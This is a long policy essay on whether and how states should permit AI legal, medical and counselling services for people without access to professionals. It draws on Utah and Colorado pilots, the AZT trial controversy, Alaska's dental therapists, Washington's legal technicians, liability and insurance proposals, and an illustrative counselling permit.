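The policy is a three-year pilot that should run until September 2028. Colorado could adopt it without a formal rule change because it leaves the law as it was, but for the same reason it protects companies less than it appears to. The Utah committee's draft mistakenly calls it a safe harbor. Companies are still open to private lawsuits, and the policy has no force outside Colorado, so another state could prosecute a company for offering the same tool there. Bednarz and colleagues warn that where this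 is the only protection, some companies may stay out of the market because they lack enough certainty to justify the cost of building and testing a good product.

Under the policy, the service may still count as practicing law, so a lawyer who helps a company meet the condition about lawyers may be breaking the profession's ethics rules. Lawyers also cost money, so the more of their time the state requires, the less a tool can help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

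The larger weakness is that Colorado will learn very little. Companies do not have to report how many people they serve or how those people's cases end, and the regulator lacks the resources to search for violations. When the three years are up, officials will have only complaints and whatever outside researchers have collected. Utah also learned little from its sandbox, even with mandatory reports.

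### Exempting software from the ban

Some reformers would go further and limit the ban to humans. A Texas statute already says that the practice of law does not include software, books or forms that "clearly and conspicuously state" that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Utah committee's draft, dated August 2026, proposes something similar. AI could give legal help in Utah as long as it displayed notices saying that:

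1. it is not a lawyer and does not provide the same service as one;
2. what the user tells it is not confidential and could be used in a lawsuit;
3. it can make mistakes and does not replace advice from a licensed person.

Unlike Colorado's policy, this would change the law itself and so give companies much firmer protection from the ban. Users could still sue for negligence or fraud, although the committee admits that many could not afford to. The committee has not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does.

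| | Utah's sandbox | Colorado's policy | Utah's proposed exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers that the court approves | Any provider that meets the conditions | Any tool that displays the notices |
| Lawyer's involvement | Depends on the service | Required | Not required in the draft |
| Reports on results | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Protection from the ban | The court waives its rules | The regulator promises not to act | The ban no longer applies |
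| End date | 2027 | Three years from September 2025 | None |

The notice about confidentiality is useful, because many people probably assume that a chat about their lawsuit is private. The other two notices would help less. Lynn White turned to ChatGPT in her eviction case because she could not afford a lawyer, and a notice that software cannot replace one would not have given her a better option. As drafted, the exemption would cover both a carefully tested eviction tool and an untested general-purpose chatbot. It would also cover custody disputes, which Colorado excludes.

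The National Center for State Courts offers states three options: permit vetted AI tools, test them in a sandbox, or limit the ban on unlicensed legal practice to people who falsely present themselves as lawyers. The third option would let human helpers as well as software give legal advice. The ban would still cover impostors, but not someone who sold bad advice about wills while admitting that he was not a lawyer. His customers would have to rely on consumer law.

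Utah's draft exempts only software, so a chatbot could tell a debtor which defence to raise, while an unlicensed volunteer with Upsolve's training and 12-page guide would still need separate permission to say the same thing. The volunteer does not seem more dangerous than the chatbot. A chatbot may have more legal information, but the volunteer follows a checked script and can see when a client is confused.

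New York legislators are considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots. Sateesh Nori's organisation developed a chatbot called Roxanne to help tenants get repairs and another tool to help them recover deposits. He told the Utah committee that the bill could shut down both.

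## Does a lower standard for underserved people become permanent?

A tenant who relies on a chatbot like Roxanne will often face a landlord who has a lawyer. Permitting the chatbot helps the tenant, but it also means accepting this inequality. Critics fear that the stopgap will become the permanent standard for poor people. They argue that governments pay for more experts mainly when people without them complain loudly enough, and that a cheap substitute reduces the complaints. Waiting lists would shrink as people gave up on them, and legislators would point to the app as their solution. The people left with it would mostly be too poor to have much influence, and people who can afford professionals would have little reason to campaign on their behalf.

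The problem could even be hidden in official figures. The number of eligible people whom American legal aid groups turn away is a strong argument for giving the groups more money. If many of those people asked ChatGPT instead, that number would fall, although the groups would not have helped any more people.

This objection combines three claims. The first is that a two-tier system unfairly gives people worse help just because they are poor. That can be true even if the weaker service leaves every user better off than no service would. But banning the service would not give anyone a lawyer, so unfairness is a better argument for funding legal aid than for banning chatbots.

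Critics also say that providers exploit people who have nowhere else to go. Whether this is true depends on the terms the providers offer. Finally, critics predict that the stopgap will delay something better. Past stopgaps offer some evidence about this, since it depends on how governments and professions behave.

### The dispute over AZT trials

In 1994 an American trial showed that the drug AZT could reduce transmission of HIV from pregnant women to their babies by two-thirds. The treatment, which started as early as the 14th week of pregnancy, soon became standard in rich countries. But the full course cost about $800, according to The New York Review of Books, and many women in poor countries did not see a doctor early enough in pregnancy to start it.

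Researchers therefore tested shorter courses, which cost about $50, in Africa, Thailand and elsewhere. In most of the trials, the comparison group received a placebo. The researchers could not have done this in the United States, where withholding a proven treatment from these women would have been unethical.

Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* describes a September 1997 article in which two of the group's doctors, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, attacked 15 such studies. They argued that a local lack of treatment could not justify a lower standard, since women in these countries went without AZT because of its price, not because doctors thought it unsuitable. They wanted researchers to compare the short course with the full one, so that every woman in a trial received an effective drug. An editorial in the same journal likened the trials to the Tuskegee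 study, in which US government researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin became available.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, the heads of the two American health agencies that funded many of the trials, defended them. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in International Research* sets out the defenders' case. Women in these countries normally got no treatment, so joining a trial left them no worse off. A placebo trial would need fewer participants and finish sooner. The full course would remain unaffordable for the foreseeable future, so a comparison with it would do little to help these countries decide what to do.

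Suppose a trial had found that 15% of babies caught HIV after the short course and 10% after the full one. A health minister who could afford only the short course would still not know how many babies would have caught HIV with no treatment, so could not tell whether the short course was worth buying. Some African doctors also resented being told what research their countries could host. In Time, the AIDS researcher David Ho quoted Edward Mbidde of Uganda, who called this "ethical imperialism".

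In February 1998 the Thai trial showed that the short course reduced transmission by 51%. Its organisers stopped using placebos there and in a trial in Côte d'Ivoire. Studdert and Brennan (1998), in *Clinical trials in developing countries*, report that both sides said the result vindicated them.

The trial gave poor countries information they could use, as its defenders said, but Lurie and Wolfe were right that "no treatment" was partly a result of decisions that people could change. Studdert and Brennan cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 1998, weeks after the Thai result, that the price of AZT had been cut for pregnant women in poor countries. Similarly, when a regulator compares a chatbot with the help people actually get, that help depends on how much the state chooses to spend on clinics and legal aid.

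Public Citizen, Lurie and Wolfe's group, did not object to poor countries using the cheaper short-course treatment. In its *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials*, the group blames unnecessary infections largely on governments' failure to introduce short courses five years earlier. One can therefore oppose a lower standard for research participants and still support giving a weaker treatment to patients who would otherwise get none.

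### Can exploiting people be worse than ignoring them?

Many people would condemn a company that charges tenants too much for mediocre legal software but not a law firm that serves no tenants, even though only the company has helped any.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the idea behind this puzzle the *non-worseness claim*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the claim is that if one party has a right not to deal with another at all, then dealing with them cannot be worse than not dealing with them, as long as both sides benefit, both consent and nobody else is harmed. Most philosophers who write about exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim. Even if it is true, it might mean that the law firm deserves more blame than it gets, rather than that the software company is excused.

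Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that a right to refuse a deal does not include a right to set its terms. Two people who bake a cake together, one supplying the ingredients and the other the skill, were each free to choose a different partner, but neither may decide alone how to divide the cake. Kates applies this to factory owners and workers, who produce goods together. The argument fits AI services less well because most users are customers, although people in a pilot help produce the data a company needs to expand.

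Doctronic had no duty to serve patients in Utah, but that alone does not make it fair to ask them to accept a $200 limit on claims for injury. Someone with no other way to renew a prescription cannot easily refuse.

The main objection to the non-worseness claim concerns why one side has so little bargaining power. Malmqvist's *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* argues that a voluntary deal that benefits both sides can be worse than neglect when it takes advantage of an unjust situation. The stronger party is then complicit in the injustice, whereas someone who stays away may not be. This argument seems right for a company that lobbies against legal aid and sells software to the people who lose it, but less convincing for a nonprofit like Upsolve, which made no money from the debtors it helped.

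Banning an exploitative deal may leave the weaker party worse off. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Allen Wood's suggestion to instead give people enough resources that they no longer need to accept bad terms. Regulating the terms can also work if the provider would rather improve them than leave. Utah's AI office proposed removing Doctronic's limit on damages for prescription renewals, and the company stayed in the pilot.

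A government can rely on the non-worseness claim less than a company can. A company may have a right not to serve poor patients, but a state that owes its residents basic care has no such right, so it cannot defend an inferior service by saying it could have provided nothing. The claim also assumes that the deal harms nobody else, which is false if a stopgap delays better care for other people.

### Does AI take money from basic care?

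A stopgap could delay better care by using up the money for it. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument using a framework from Paul Farmer, a doctor and anthropologist who worked in Haiti and Rwanda. Farmer held that good care needs staff, stuff (such as medicines and equipment), space, systems and social support.

McCoy and colleagues argue that AI cannot make up for a lack of basic resources. Even a perfect sepsis prediction won't save a patient if the hospital has no antibiotics. More than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. In Thailand, a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease did very well in early tests but failed in clinics, where there were problems with internet connections, lighting, staff training and patients' trust. South Africa's nurse-prescribing programme had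 a similar problem when the province ran out of HIV drugs.

They also worry that spending on AI could displace other spending, because a month of cloud computing could cost as much as a supply of essential medicines. They want health systems to secure the basics first and funders to match spending on AI with spending on the rest of the system. They do not call for a halt to AI, and they accept that readiness depends on the place and the tool.

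The argument is strongest when AI and basic care compete for the same public money. AI Consult was cheap for Penda Health to run, but Penda already had electricity, computers and trained clinicians. For a clinic without these, the software would be the smallest expense. The argument is much weaker when a patient pays for a chatbot on her own phone, because a health ministry would not have had that money to spend. The risk then is that officials feel less pressure to spend the money they do have.

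### Is there a right to medical AI?

Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, think the choice between AI and basic infrastructure is false. They start from an international treaty that recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". Governments must move towards this standard as quickly and effectively as their resources allow, though they do not have to achieve it at once.

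They therefore argue that if medical AI improves care or brings it to more people at a reasonable cost, governments must not restrict it unnecessarily, and those that can afford it may have to invest in it. A government would have to weigh the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Prince and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for considering only the risks. The right covers useful kinds of AI rather than a particular product, much as a right to vaccines is not a right to one company's vaccine.

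Prince and colleagues consider the worry that AI will create different standards of care in different communities. They reply that a slight loss of quality can be justified if many more people get care they could not otherwise have had. But they also say that standards of health should not differ between cities and the countryside. These two positions are compatible only if the lower quality is temporary.

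Their account does include a reason to expect improvement, because the minimum that a government owes rises as better care becomes affordable. A chatbot that satisfies the duty today might not satisfy it in ten years. But they think remote communities are unlikely ever to have the same resources as cities, because providing specialists for so few people costs too much. They are in effect defending a permanent difference in who provides care to these communities, and they hope AI will narrow the difference in quality.

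The right is also hard to enforce. The United States, where most of these AI services operate, signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it. Even where the treaty binds a government, the phrase "as quickly as possible" gives officials a lot of discretion to leave a stopgap in place.

### What happened to the cheaper HIV treatments

The years after the AZT trials are a good test of whether a lower standard lasts. By the early 2000s, rich countries were giving pregnant women with HIV a combination of three drugs. Poor countries started small programmes around 2000, mostly using a single dose of one drug, nevirapine (Chersich, Newbatt and colleagues, 2018, *UNICEF’s contribution to the adoption and implementation of option B+*).

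A stopgap can make better care less effective when it arrives. Zimbabwe relied mainly on single-dose nevirapine from 2002 to 2009. *WHO 2010 Guidelines for Prevention of Mother-to-Child HIV Transmission in Zimbabwe* used a model to estimate that 25.8% of babies would have HIV by 18 months if their mothers took no HIV drugs during pregnancy, compared with 10.9% if their mothers took three drugs while pregnant and breastfeeding. It also estimated that single-dose nevirapine slightly shortened mothers' lives, probably because it can leave behind a virus that resists later treatment.

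The change came from Malawi. The World Health Organization's 2010 guidelines reserved lifelong treatment for women whose immune systems were already weak, which clinics had to confirm with a blood test. Only about 50 of Malawi's 417 HIV treatment clinics had a working machine for the test. In 2011 the government decided to skip the test and offer lifelong treatment to every pregnant woman with HIV. The Global Fund, a major donor, at first refused to pay for the plan because it went beyond the guidelines.

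Malawi paid for the policy by revising the budgets of its existing Global Fund grants and with new money from the American government and other donors, and introduced it across the country within six months. UNICEF and others then campaigned for it internationally. In the 22 countries with the most HIV, the share of pregnant women with the virus who received lifelong treatment rose from 15% in 2010 to 74% in 2015. New infections among children fell by about half.

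The lower standard lasted roughly ten years and then mostly disappeared. This counts against the strongest version of the prediction, that a lower standard becomes permanent, but the delay still mattered to a child who caught HIV in 2005. It is also unclear whether the cheap treatments delayed the switch to better drugs. Without them, poor countries might have adopted the better drugs sooner, or they might have provided nothing during those years.

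### Alaska's dental therapists

Many villages in western Alaska have no resident dentist, and people used to wait for one to fly in. In the mid-2000s, tribal health organisations began employing dental therapists, who train for about two years. They fill cavities and pull teeth, supervised by a dentist who is often in another town. The first therapists trained in New Zealand because no American school offered the course.

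The American Dental Association and Alaska's dental society objected that only dentists should perform irreversible procedures, and in 2006 they sued to stop the therapists. A state judge ruled against them in 2007, finding that federal law on tribal health care overrode Alaska's licensing rules.

The available evidence favours the therapists. Kenneth Bolin (2008), in *Assessment of Treatment Provided by Dental Health Aide Therapists in Alaska*, audited the records of about 400 patients and found no significant sign that therapists' irreversible treatments were worse than dentists'. Donald Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Dental Therapists Linked to Improved Dental Outcomes for Alaska Native Communities*, compared communities in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta over about ten years. Where therapists had worked more days, children and adults had fewer teeth extracted and received more preventive care.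 Therapists were not assigned to communities at random, so other differences between the communities may explain part of this.

The therapists still work in the villages two decades later, so this stopgap became permanent. But the villages lacked dentists long before the therapists came, and nothing suggests that dentists would have moved there if the lawsuit had succeeded. A permanent second tier of care is also less troubling when its patients lose fewer teeth. Several other states have since licensed dental therapists, starting with Minnesota in 2009.

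### Washington's legal technicians

Washington State's experience was almost the opposite. In 2012 its Supreme Court created a licence for legal technicians, who could advise clients and prepare documents in family cases without a lawyer's supervision. The state bar association's governors had opposed the idea, but the court put the association in charge of the programme.

In June 2020 the court decided to stop admitting new technicians, though existing ones could continue to practise. Chief Justice Debra Stephens cited the cost of sustaining the programme and the small number of people interested in joining it. The state had fewer than 50 technicians at the time. Justice Barbara Madsen dissented.

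The court did not say that technicians had harmed anyone. In their 2017 *Preliminary Evaluation of the Washington State Limited License Legal Technician Program*, Thomas Clarke and Rebecca Sandefur reported that the clients they interviewed thought the help was competent and worth the price. The court's own rules partly caused the low numbers. Applicants originally needed 3,000 hours of experience under a lawyer, as well as courses and examinations, and for years the licence did not let them speak for a client in court. These requirements were meant to protect clients, but they made the licence expensive to get and limited what a technician could earn from it.

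This stopgap ended long before the shortage did. Closing it did not produce any new lawyers for people who could not afford one, so removing the weaker service did not lead to the better one that critics wanted.

In both states, the profession warned about quality, but little evidence emerged to support either warning. Such warnings can be right, since dentists and lawyers can recognise mistakes that patients and clients miss. But a regulator should ask a profession that opposes a stopgap how it would serve the same people instead, and by when.

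The case for blocking AI is also weaker than the case for blocking therapists or technicians, because a ban on purpose-built AI tools would leave ChatGPT available. The ban could remove the tools that somebody had tested while leaving the second tier in place. Washington's court, by contrast, could close its programme to newcomers because nobody could become a technician without a licence.

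## Which conditions from earlier schemes would work for AI?

A state that wants as much control over an AI service as Washington had over its legal technicians has to set conditions before the service starts. It can choose from those used in the four earlier schemes. The table uses American rules for drugs, and the World Health Organization's advice and South Africa's STRETCH programme for task-shifting.

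| | Expanded access | Right to try | Emergency authorization | Task-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Serious disease, no satisfactory alternative, no place in a trial | Life-threatening disease, approved treatments exhausted, no place in a trial | Declared emergency, no adequate and available alternative | Patients who fit the protocol |
| Minimum evidence | Potential benefit justifies the risk; more evidence for larger groups | Phase 1 completed | Reasonable to believe the product may be effective | Treatment already proven, new kind of worker |
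| Scope | One drug for a patient or defined group | One drug for one patient | One product for stated uses | Listed tasks |
| Supervision | Doctor, ethics board and FDA | Doctor | Conditions set by the FDA | Senior staff, with referral to a doctor |
| Consent | Detailed federal rules | Written, but undefined | Patients learn the risks and may refuse | As for ordinary care |
| Monitoring | Prompt reports of serious harm | Yearly reports | Records and reports of harm | Continuing supervision |
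| Liability | Ordinary law | Companies largely immune | Wide immunity for COVID-19 products | Ordinary law |
| Expiry | Usually one course of treatment for a single patient | When the drug is approved or development stops | When the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | None |

### Who should be allowed to use the service?

Under expanded access, a doctor has to confirm that the patient has no satisfactory alternative. Most people who open a counselling app do so without a doctor, so a regulator needs other limits. It can restrict who uses the service, where the company offers it or what tasks it performs. It can also require the service to refer some users to a professional.

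The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures that combines several of these conditions. The bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), lets a state confine a new AI service to areas short of health workers or cap its number of patients. A clause headed "Patient Right to Try & Expanded Access" lets other patients use the service if a physician attests that they meet one of six criteria.

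The clause could exclude people who have no care. One criterion is being unable to see a suitable clinician soon enough, but someone in that position will also struggle to get a physician's attestation. Another criterion is having multiple chronic conditions, which would admit a person with diabetes and high blood pressure who already has a good doctor.

Existing records would be a better test. A legal aid office could give an access code to each eligible person it turns away, and a clinic could do the same for people on its waiting list. This would raise *s*, the share of users who would otherwise have no service, without requiring another appointment. But it would miss people who never asked for help, often because they did not know where to ask.

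Geographic limits are easy to check but crude. Johansson lost her therapist because of the price, which can happen even in a city with many therapists, and someone in a county with none may see one online.

Limits on which tasks an AI may do work even if the company knows nothing about the user. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Limiting AI to narrow tasks also reduces the harm when people use it instead of seeing a doctor, because software is more likely to match a doctor at renewing a familiar drug than at diagnosing a new illness. But people with complicated problems, who may have the fewest alternatives, get no help.

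Utah's clinical agreements also list the situations in which the AI must stop and hand the case to a person. Each referral costs the company money, but the office says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. A duty to refer still achieves little if no professional is available.

Task limits and a duty to refer make sense for every AI service. Limits on whom a service may serve, or where, are harder to enforce. They are mainly worthwhile when the service is much worse than a professional, because using it in place of one then does the most harm.

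### How much evidence should come first?

Under expanded access, the FDA asks for more evidence as the number of patients grows. A regulator could do the same with AI, but it would need to decide what counts as a pass. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, and saying, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

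No single pass mark could be right everywhere. Software that misses 20% of sepsis cases would help a clinic that now misses 40% and harm one that misses 10%. The regulator has to decide what to compare the software with before it can set the pass mark.

Utah has improved its test for Doctronic. The AI could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state's AI office now requires 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance. The office also says a company cannot advance if it misses a benchmark in its agreement.

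### How can scarce experts supervise?

Every earlier scheme relied on professionals to treat patients, supervise workers or accept referrals. An AI service that needs as much of their time will not relieve the shortage.

Suppose 1,000 people each have one AI counselling session a week, and a therapist takes five minutes to read a session. Reading them all would take 83 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs. Reading a random 5% would take about four hours. But if one session in 1,000 contains a dangerous fault, a therapist who reads 50 sessions a week will find one only every 20 weeks on average.

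Utah's draft law on clinical AI lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review, according to Nonalgorithmic. These include checking only a sample of outputs, checking an output after the patient has received it, and giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly. A company could run a system without meaningful review only under a sandbox agreement.

More human review does not always improve results. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects human oversight to make results worse as models become more accurate (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). This could happen if reviewers overrule good advice, and the health workers in Nigeria did little better than chance at choosing which suggestions to follow. But staff in the Therabot trial had to step in about once for every four users, so removing them would have been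 reckless.

The amount of review should depend on how often reviewers find something wrong. Clinicians could start by reading everything and read less if they rarely had to intervene. They would then have more time for the people the AI refers to them.

Reviewers also worry about being sued. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Utah's draft would presume that a clinician who followed a wrong AI output had met the standard of care, unless information the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. Both the risk of being sued and Utah's presumption give reviewers a reason to agree with the software, which makes their review less useful.

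### What can users consent to?

A doctor can explain an experimental drug to a patient and answer questions, but someone using an AI service usually has only a notice to read. The Cicero Institute's bill requires patients of a fully autonomous service to acknowledge that it has no routine human oversight and that they may seek care from a human "at any time". The statement about human care is of little use to people who turned to the AI because they could not find a human to treat them.

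In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, Markovich (2026) argues that users generally understand that legal AI tools are not lawyers. Markovich, who runs a trade association for companies that offer such tools, wants states to rely on disclosure and consumer law. Users probably do know that a tool is not a lawyer, but they can know that without knowing how often it is wrong or how much harm a mistake could do.

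*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) gives the example of Joe, whose airline refuses to refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would charge $500 and an AI service charges $10. Using the AI may be sensible even if it is often wrong, as long as the worst outcome is losing the claim. But if the AI invents a precedent and Joe files it, a court may make him pay. If he does not know about that risk, he may agree to a bad deal.

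Consent works better for matters users can judge, such as the price, who can read their conversations and whether a human is involved, than for quality, so a regulator has to set the minimum quality itself. It could also require companies to publish measured results, such as how many of their last 1,000 users who faced a debt claim lost by default.

### What changes when the product is software?

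Monitoring should be much cheaper than in the earlier schemes. During the pandemic, the FDA learned the outcomes of very few of the hydroxychloroquine courses that the government distributed. An AI service automatically records what each user typed and what it replied. If someone discovers a fault, the company can search every past conversation for it.

These records show what the service did, but not whether the user recovered or kept their home. To find that out, the company has to ask users about their symptoms, or researchers have to check court files. The records are also very sensitive. Utah requires monthly reports on how each tool performs, but these are not supposed to contain identifiable patient records.

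Because companies change their models often, evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The Cicero Institute's bill requires companies to keep a copy of every version for two years, so that the state can replay how the system handled a particular patient. But it exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another company's language model, which produces most of the advice in many apps.

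A regulator could instead tie permission to a tested version of the service. Before each significant update, the company would run a fixed set of test conversations through the new version. It would then release the update to a small share of users and keep the old version ready in case something went wrong. The company would need a contract that bars the model's supplier from making unannounced changes.

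Gradual release also limits how far a fault can spread. A bad update can affect every user on the same day, whereas a careless therapist harms only their own clients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) cites the point by Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, that an AI agent can affect more people's health in one day than any licensed clinician. If a service with 100,000 users gives an update to 1% of them first, a serious fault reaches 1,000 people before anyone has a chance to notice it. Several services may also run on the same underlying model, so a regulator that permits five of them may have less variety than it thinks.

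Shutting down a faulty service can do harm, because thousands of people with no other care would lose the service at once. The Cicero Institute's bill requires each company to have a plan for closing, including the transfer of patients' data within 72 hours. A company that offers counselling should also state in its plan who will contact users at risk.

### Should companies face lawsuits, get immunity or buy insurance?

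Amir and colleagues want companies that offer AI legal services to carry insurance that pays users directly. Suppose an error by the AI causes a court to dismiss a user's $5,000 small claim. The user applies to the insurer, which pays the $5,000 if the policy covers that type of error. The company bears $1,000 of that as a deductible, and its premiums rise if its AI makes many errors.

They argue that lawsuits are a poor remedy for these users. Someone who turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer can't easily sue the company that made it. Proving the software was at fault takes experts and a lot of money. A start-up may also serve thousands of people while owning too little to compensate even a fraction of them, which gives it less reason to prevent large losses.

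Insurers have little data for setting premiums, so Amir and colleagues suggest first covering errors that are easy to identify, such as missed filing deadlines. Cover could later extend to mistakes in strategy. They prefer this to having a lawyer review each answer, which would be expensive and could give a false sense of security.

The price of insurance would also give some indication of a tool's quality. If one user in 100 suffers a covered loss of $5,000, losses average $50 per user, before the insurer's expenses. If one in 1,000 does, they average $5. If a provider cannot afford the insurance, its tool may be doing more damage than its customers realise.

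But insurance works best when losses are independent, and software can make the same mistake for everyone. If an update led 2,000 tenants to miss a deadline at a cost of $5,000 each, the insurer would owe $10 million. It would probably cap its total payments, leaving some users without compensation. Users must also notice the error before they can seek compensation, and it may be hard to show that the error caused their loss, because a dismissed claim might have failed anyway. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, such as losing custody of a child.

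Immunity, the opposite approach, may attract companies, but most drug makers still supplied nothing after the Right to Try Act gave them broad protection. Immunity also leaves injured users to bear the whole loss. The Cicero Institute's bill offers partial immunity. While a company is in the sandbox, the bill caps damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and grief, except in cases such as gross negligence. This cap would matter a great deal in counselling, where most of the harm is non-economic.

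Full malpractice liability gives patients the strongest claim. Utah requires companies to have insurance before they treat patients, and its draft law would let a patient recover the full amount from any one of the parties that control an autonomous system. But malpractice liability depends on whether care met the professional standard. If a state knowingly permits a service below that standard, the company could lose a lawsuit for doing what its permit allows.

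A better rule for such a service might combine the approaches. The company would face ordinary lawsuits if it broke the permit, for instance by failing to refer someone in danger. If it followed the permit but made a listed error, an insurer would pay the user a fixed amount without requiring proof of fault. A service that claims to match professionals should face the same liability as they do.

### Should AI systems hold a clinician's licence?

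Several proposals would license AI much as states license doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes that an AI first take tests in each skill it would use, then work under supervision in an approved health system, like a doctor in residency. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the system would then retake updated tests every year, and a digital board could suspend its licence or require changes to the model. Clinicians and hospitals would be liable for riskier functions, and developers for those that the AI performs more independently.

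Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026. An AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam. Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. After a supervised period, the AI might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years. Such a clinic would need outside doctors for the supervised period, since it would have few or none of its own.

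Exams are a weaker test for AI than for people. A student who passes has usually also spent years with patients, while a model can pass and still fail to get the right facts from a worried person, as the Oxford-led study showed. The supervised period is therefore more important than the exam in both proposals.

The Cicero Institute's bill would license the company instead of the software. After two years on a provisional licence, the company could get a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state took more than about three or four months to decide on a complete application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days if it swore that it met the requirements. Any new rule that materially restricted these companies would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. Legislators introduced earlier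 versions in Idaho and Iowa, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

Sharfstein objects to treating AI agents like clinicians because each agent is "a technology product sold for profit". The American Medical Association takes a middle position, accepting the word "licensure" but defining it as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". This definition seems the most sensible. A doctor's licence covers a wide range of work because the state trusts the doctor to recognise the limits of their skill, and the state does not yet have grounds to trust AI systems to do so. The academic proposals also limit each licence to defined functions, so in practice they are closer to the association's view than the word "licensure" suggests.

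### When should permission end?

Permission to run an AI service because of a shortage needs a fixed end date when nobody knows how long the shortage will last. Utah's pilots last up to 12 months, and the office says it can grant two extensions of up to 12 months each. Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026. According to Tanner, a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November, so the first deadline passed before the state could learn how the AI performs without that review.

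The default when nobody makes a decision is just as important. Germany's rules for health apps end a provisional listing unless the company proves a benefit, whereas the Cicero Institute's bill gives the company permission if the regulator is slow to decide. The German rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the data. People already using a service may need extra time to leave it, just as patients already taking a drug can finish it when its emergency authorization ends.

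### An illustration: two years in a county without therapists

The permit below is invented, and its numbers are only examples. It is for a company that wants to offer AI counselling to adults in a rural county with no therapists. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions a loose precedent, Utah's agreement with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers.

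| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults in the county with mild or moderate depression or anxiety; those with a therapist elsewhere need the therapist's agreement |
| Entry test | Refers all 300 simulated users who are in danger, and at most 30 of 300 who are not |
| Scope | Conversation and structured exercises; no diagnosis or advice on medicines |
| Size | 600 users for the first six months, then up to 3,000 |
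| Referral | A licensed counsellor available by phone or video at all hours |
| Review | Counsellors read every conversation for the first 100 users, then flagged ones and a random 5% |
| Reporting | Monthly results for each model version; serious harm within 24 hours |
| Liability | Insurance before the first user, and lawsuits if the company breaks the permit |
| Expiry | Two years, unless the state renews it |

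If the service misses none of the 300 simulated users in danger, its true miss rate is probably below 1% for conversations like those in the test. Real users may express themselves differently, so counsellors also read the early conversations. The limit on unnecessary referrals protects the counsellors' time. If users needed help as often as those in the Therabot trial, 600 users would need about 20 interventions a week.

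If 1,200 people applied, a lottery could give 600 of them a place at once and the rest a place six months later. While they waited, the second group would get a list of existing services and could use anything they liked, including ChatGPT. Researchers would measure symptoms in both groups and ask what other help people had used. The difference in symptoms between the groups would estimate *v* − *w*, the gain over what residents would otherwise have had. Even if a third of the participants dropped out, the trial could probably detect a benefit as small as 0.2 on the standardised scale.

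The company would have to stop admitting users if:

- the service encouraged self-harm or failed to refer someone who clearly stated an intention to die
- more than 5% of referred users waited over 15 minutes for a counsellor
- the share of users whose symptoms clearly worsened was at least five percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

An independent reviewer would investigate before admissions resumed. Every death would need an investigation, but a simple count of suicides would be a poor threshold because some people with depression die by suicide whether or not they use the service.

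To renew the permit, the company would have to publish the trial and show a benefit of at least 0.2 after six months, with no clear increase in harm. It would also have to report how many users had stopped seeing a therapist or decided against finding one. If the results were unclear, the state could extend the permit for one year but bar new users. The county would have to report on its efforts to recruit therapists, and if it succeeded, the state would reconsider who was eligible.

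The main weakness of this permit is its cost, because a company serving one county would have to pay for counsellors at all hours and a trial of 1,200 people. Several counties could share both, or the state could pay for each user while the company collected evidence, as German insurers do. Residents could also ignore the service and keep using ChatGPT, so the service would have to offer them something better.

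### How would these conditions work for financial advice?

Britain has already adopted a similar approach for financial advice. Firms could previously offer either general guidance or a personal recommendation, which many people could not afford. Since April 2026 they have also been able to offer *targeted support*, a ready-made suggestion for a group of customers with shared characteristics (Freshfields, *FCA finalises targeted support rules*, 2026). For example, a firm might suggest that retired people who are spending their pensions too quickly withdraw money more slowly.

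A firm needs permission from the industry regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It must also have reasonable grounds to expect "a better position for the client than if that support were not provided", according to Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025). The firm has to compare its suggestion with no support, so the suggestion can be lawful even if a personal adviser would have given a better one.

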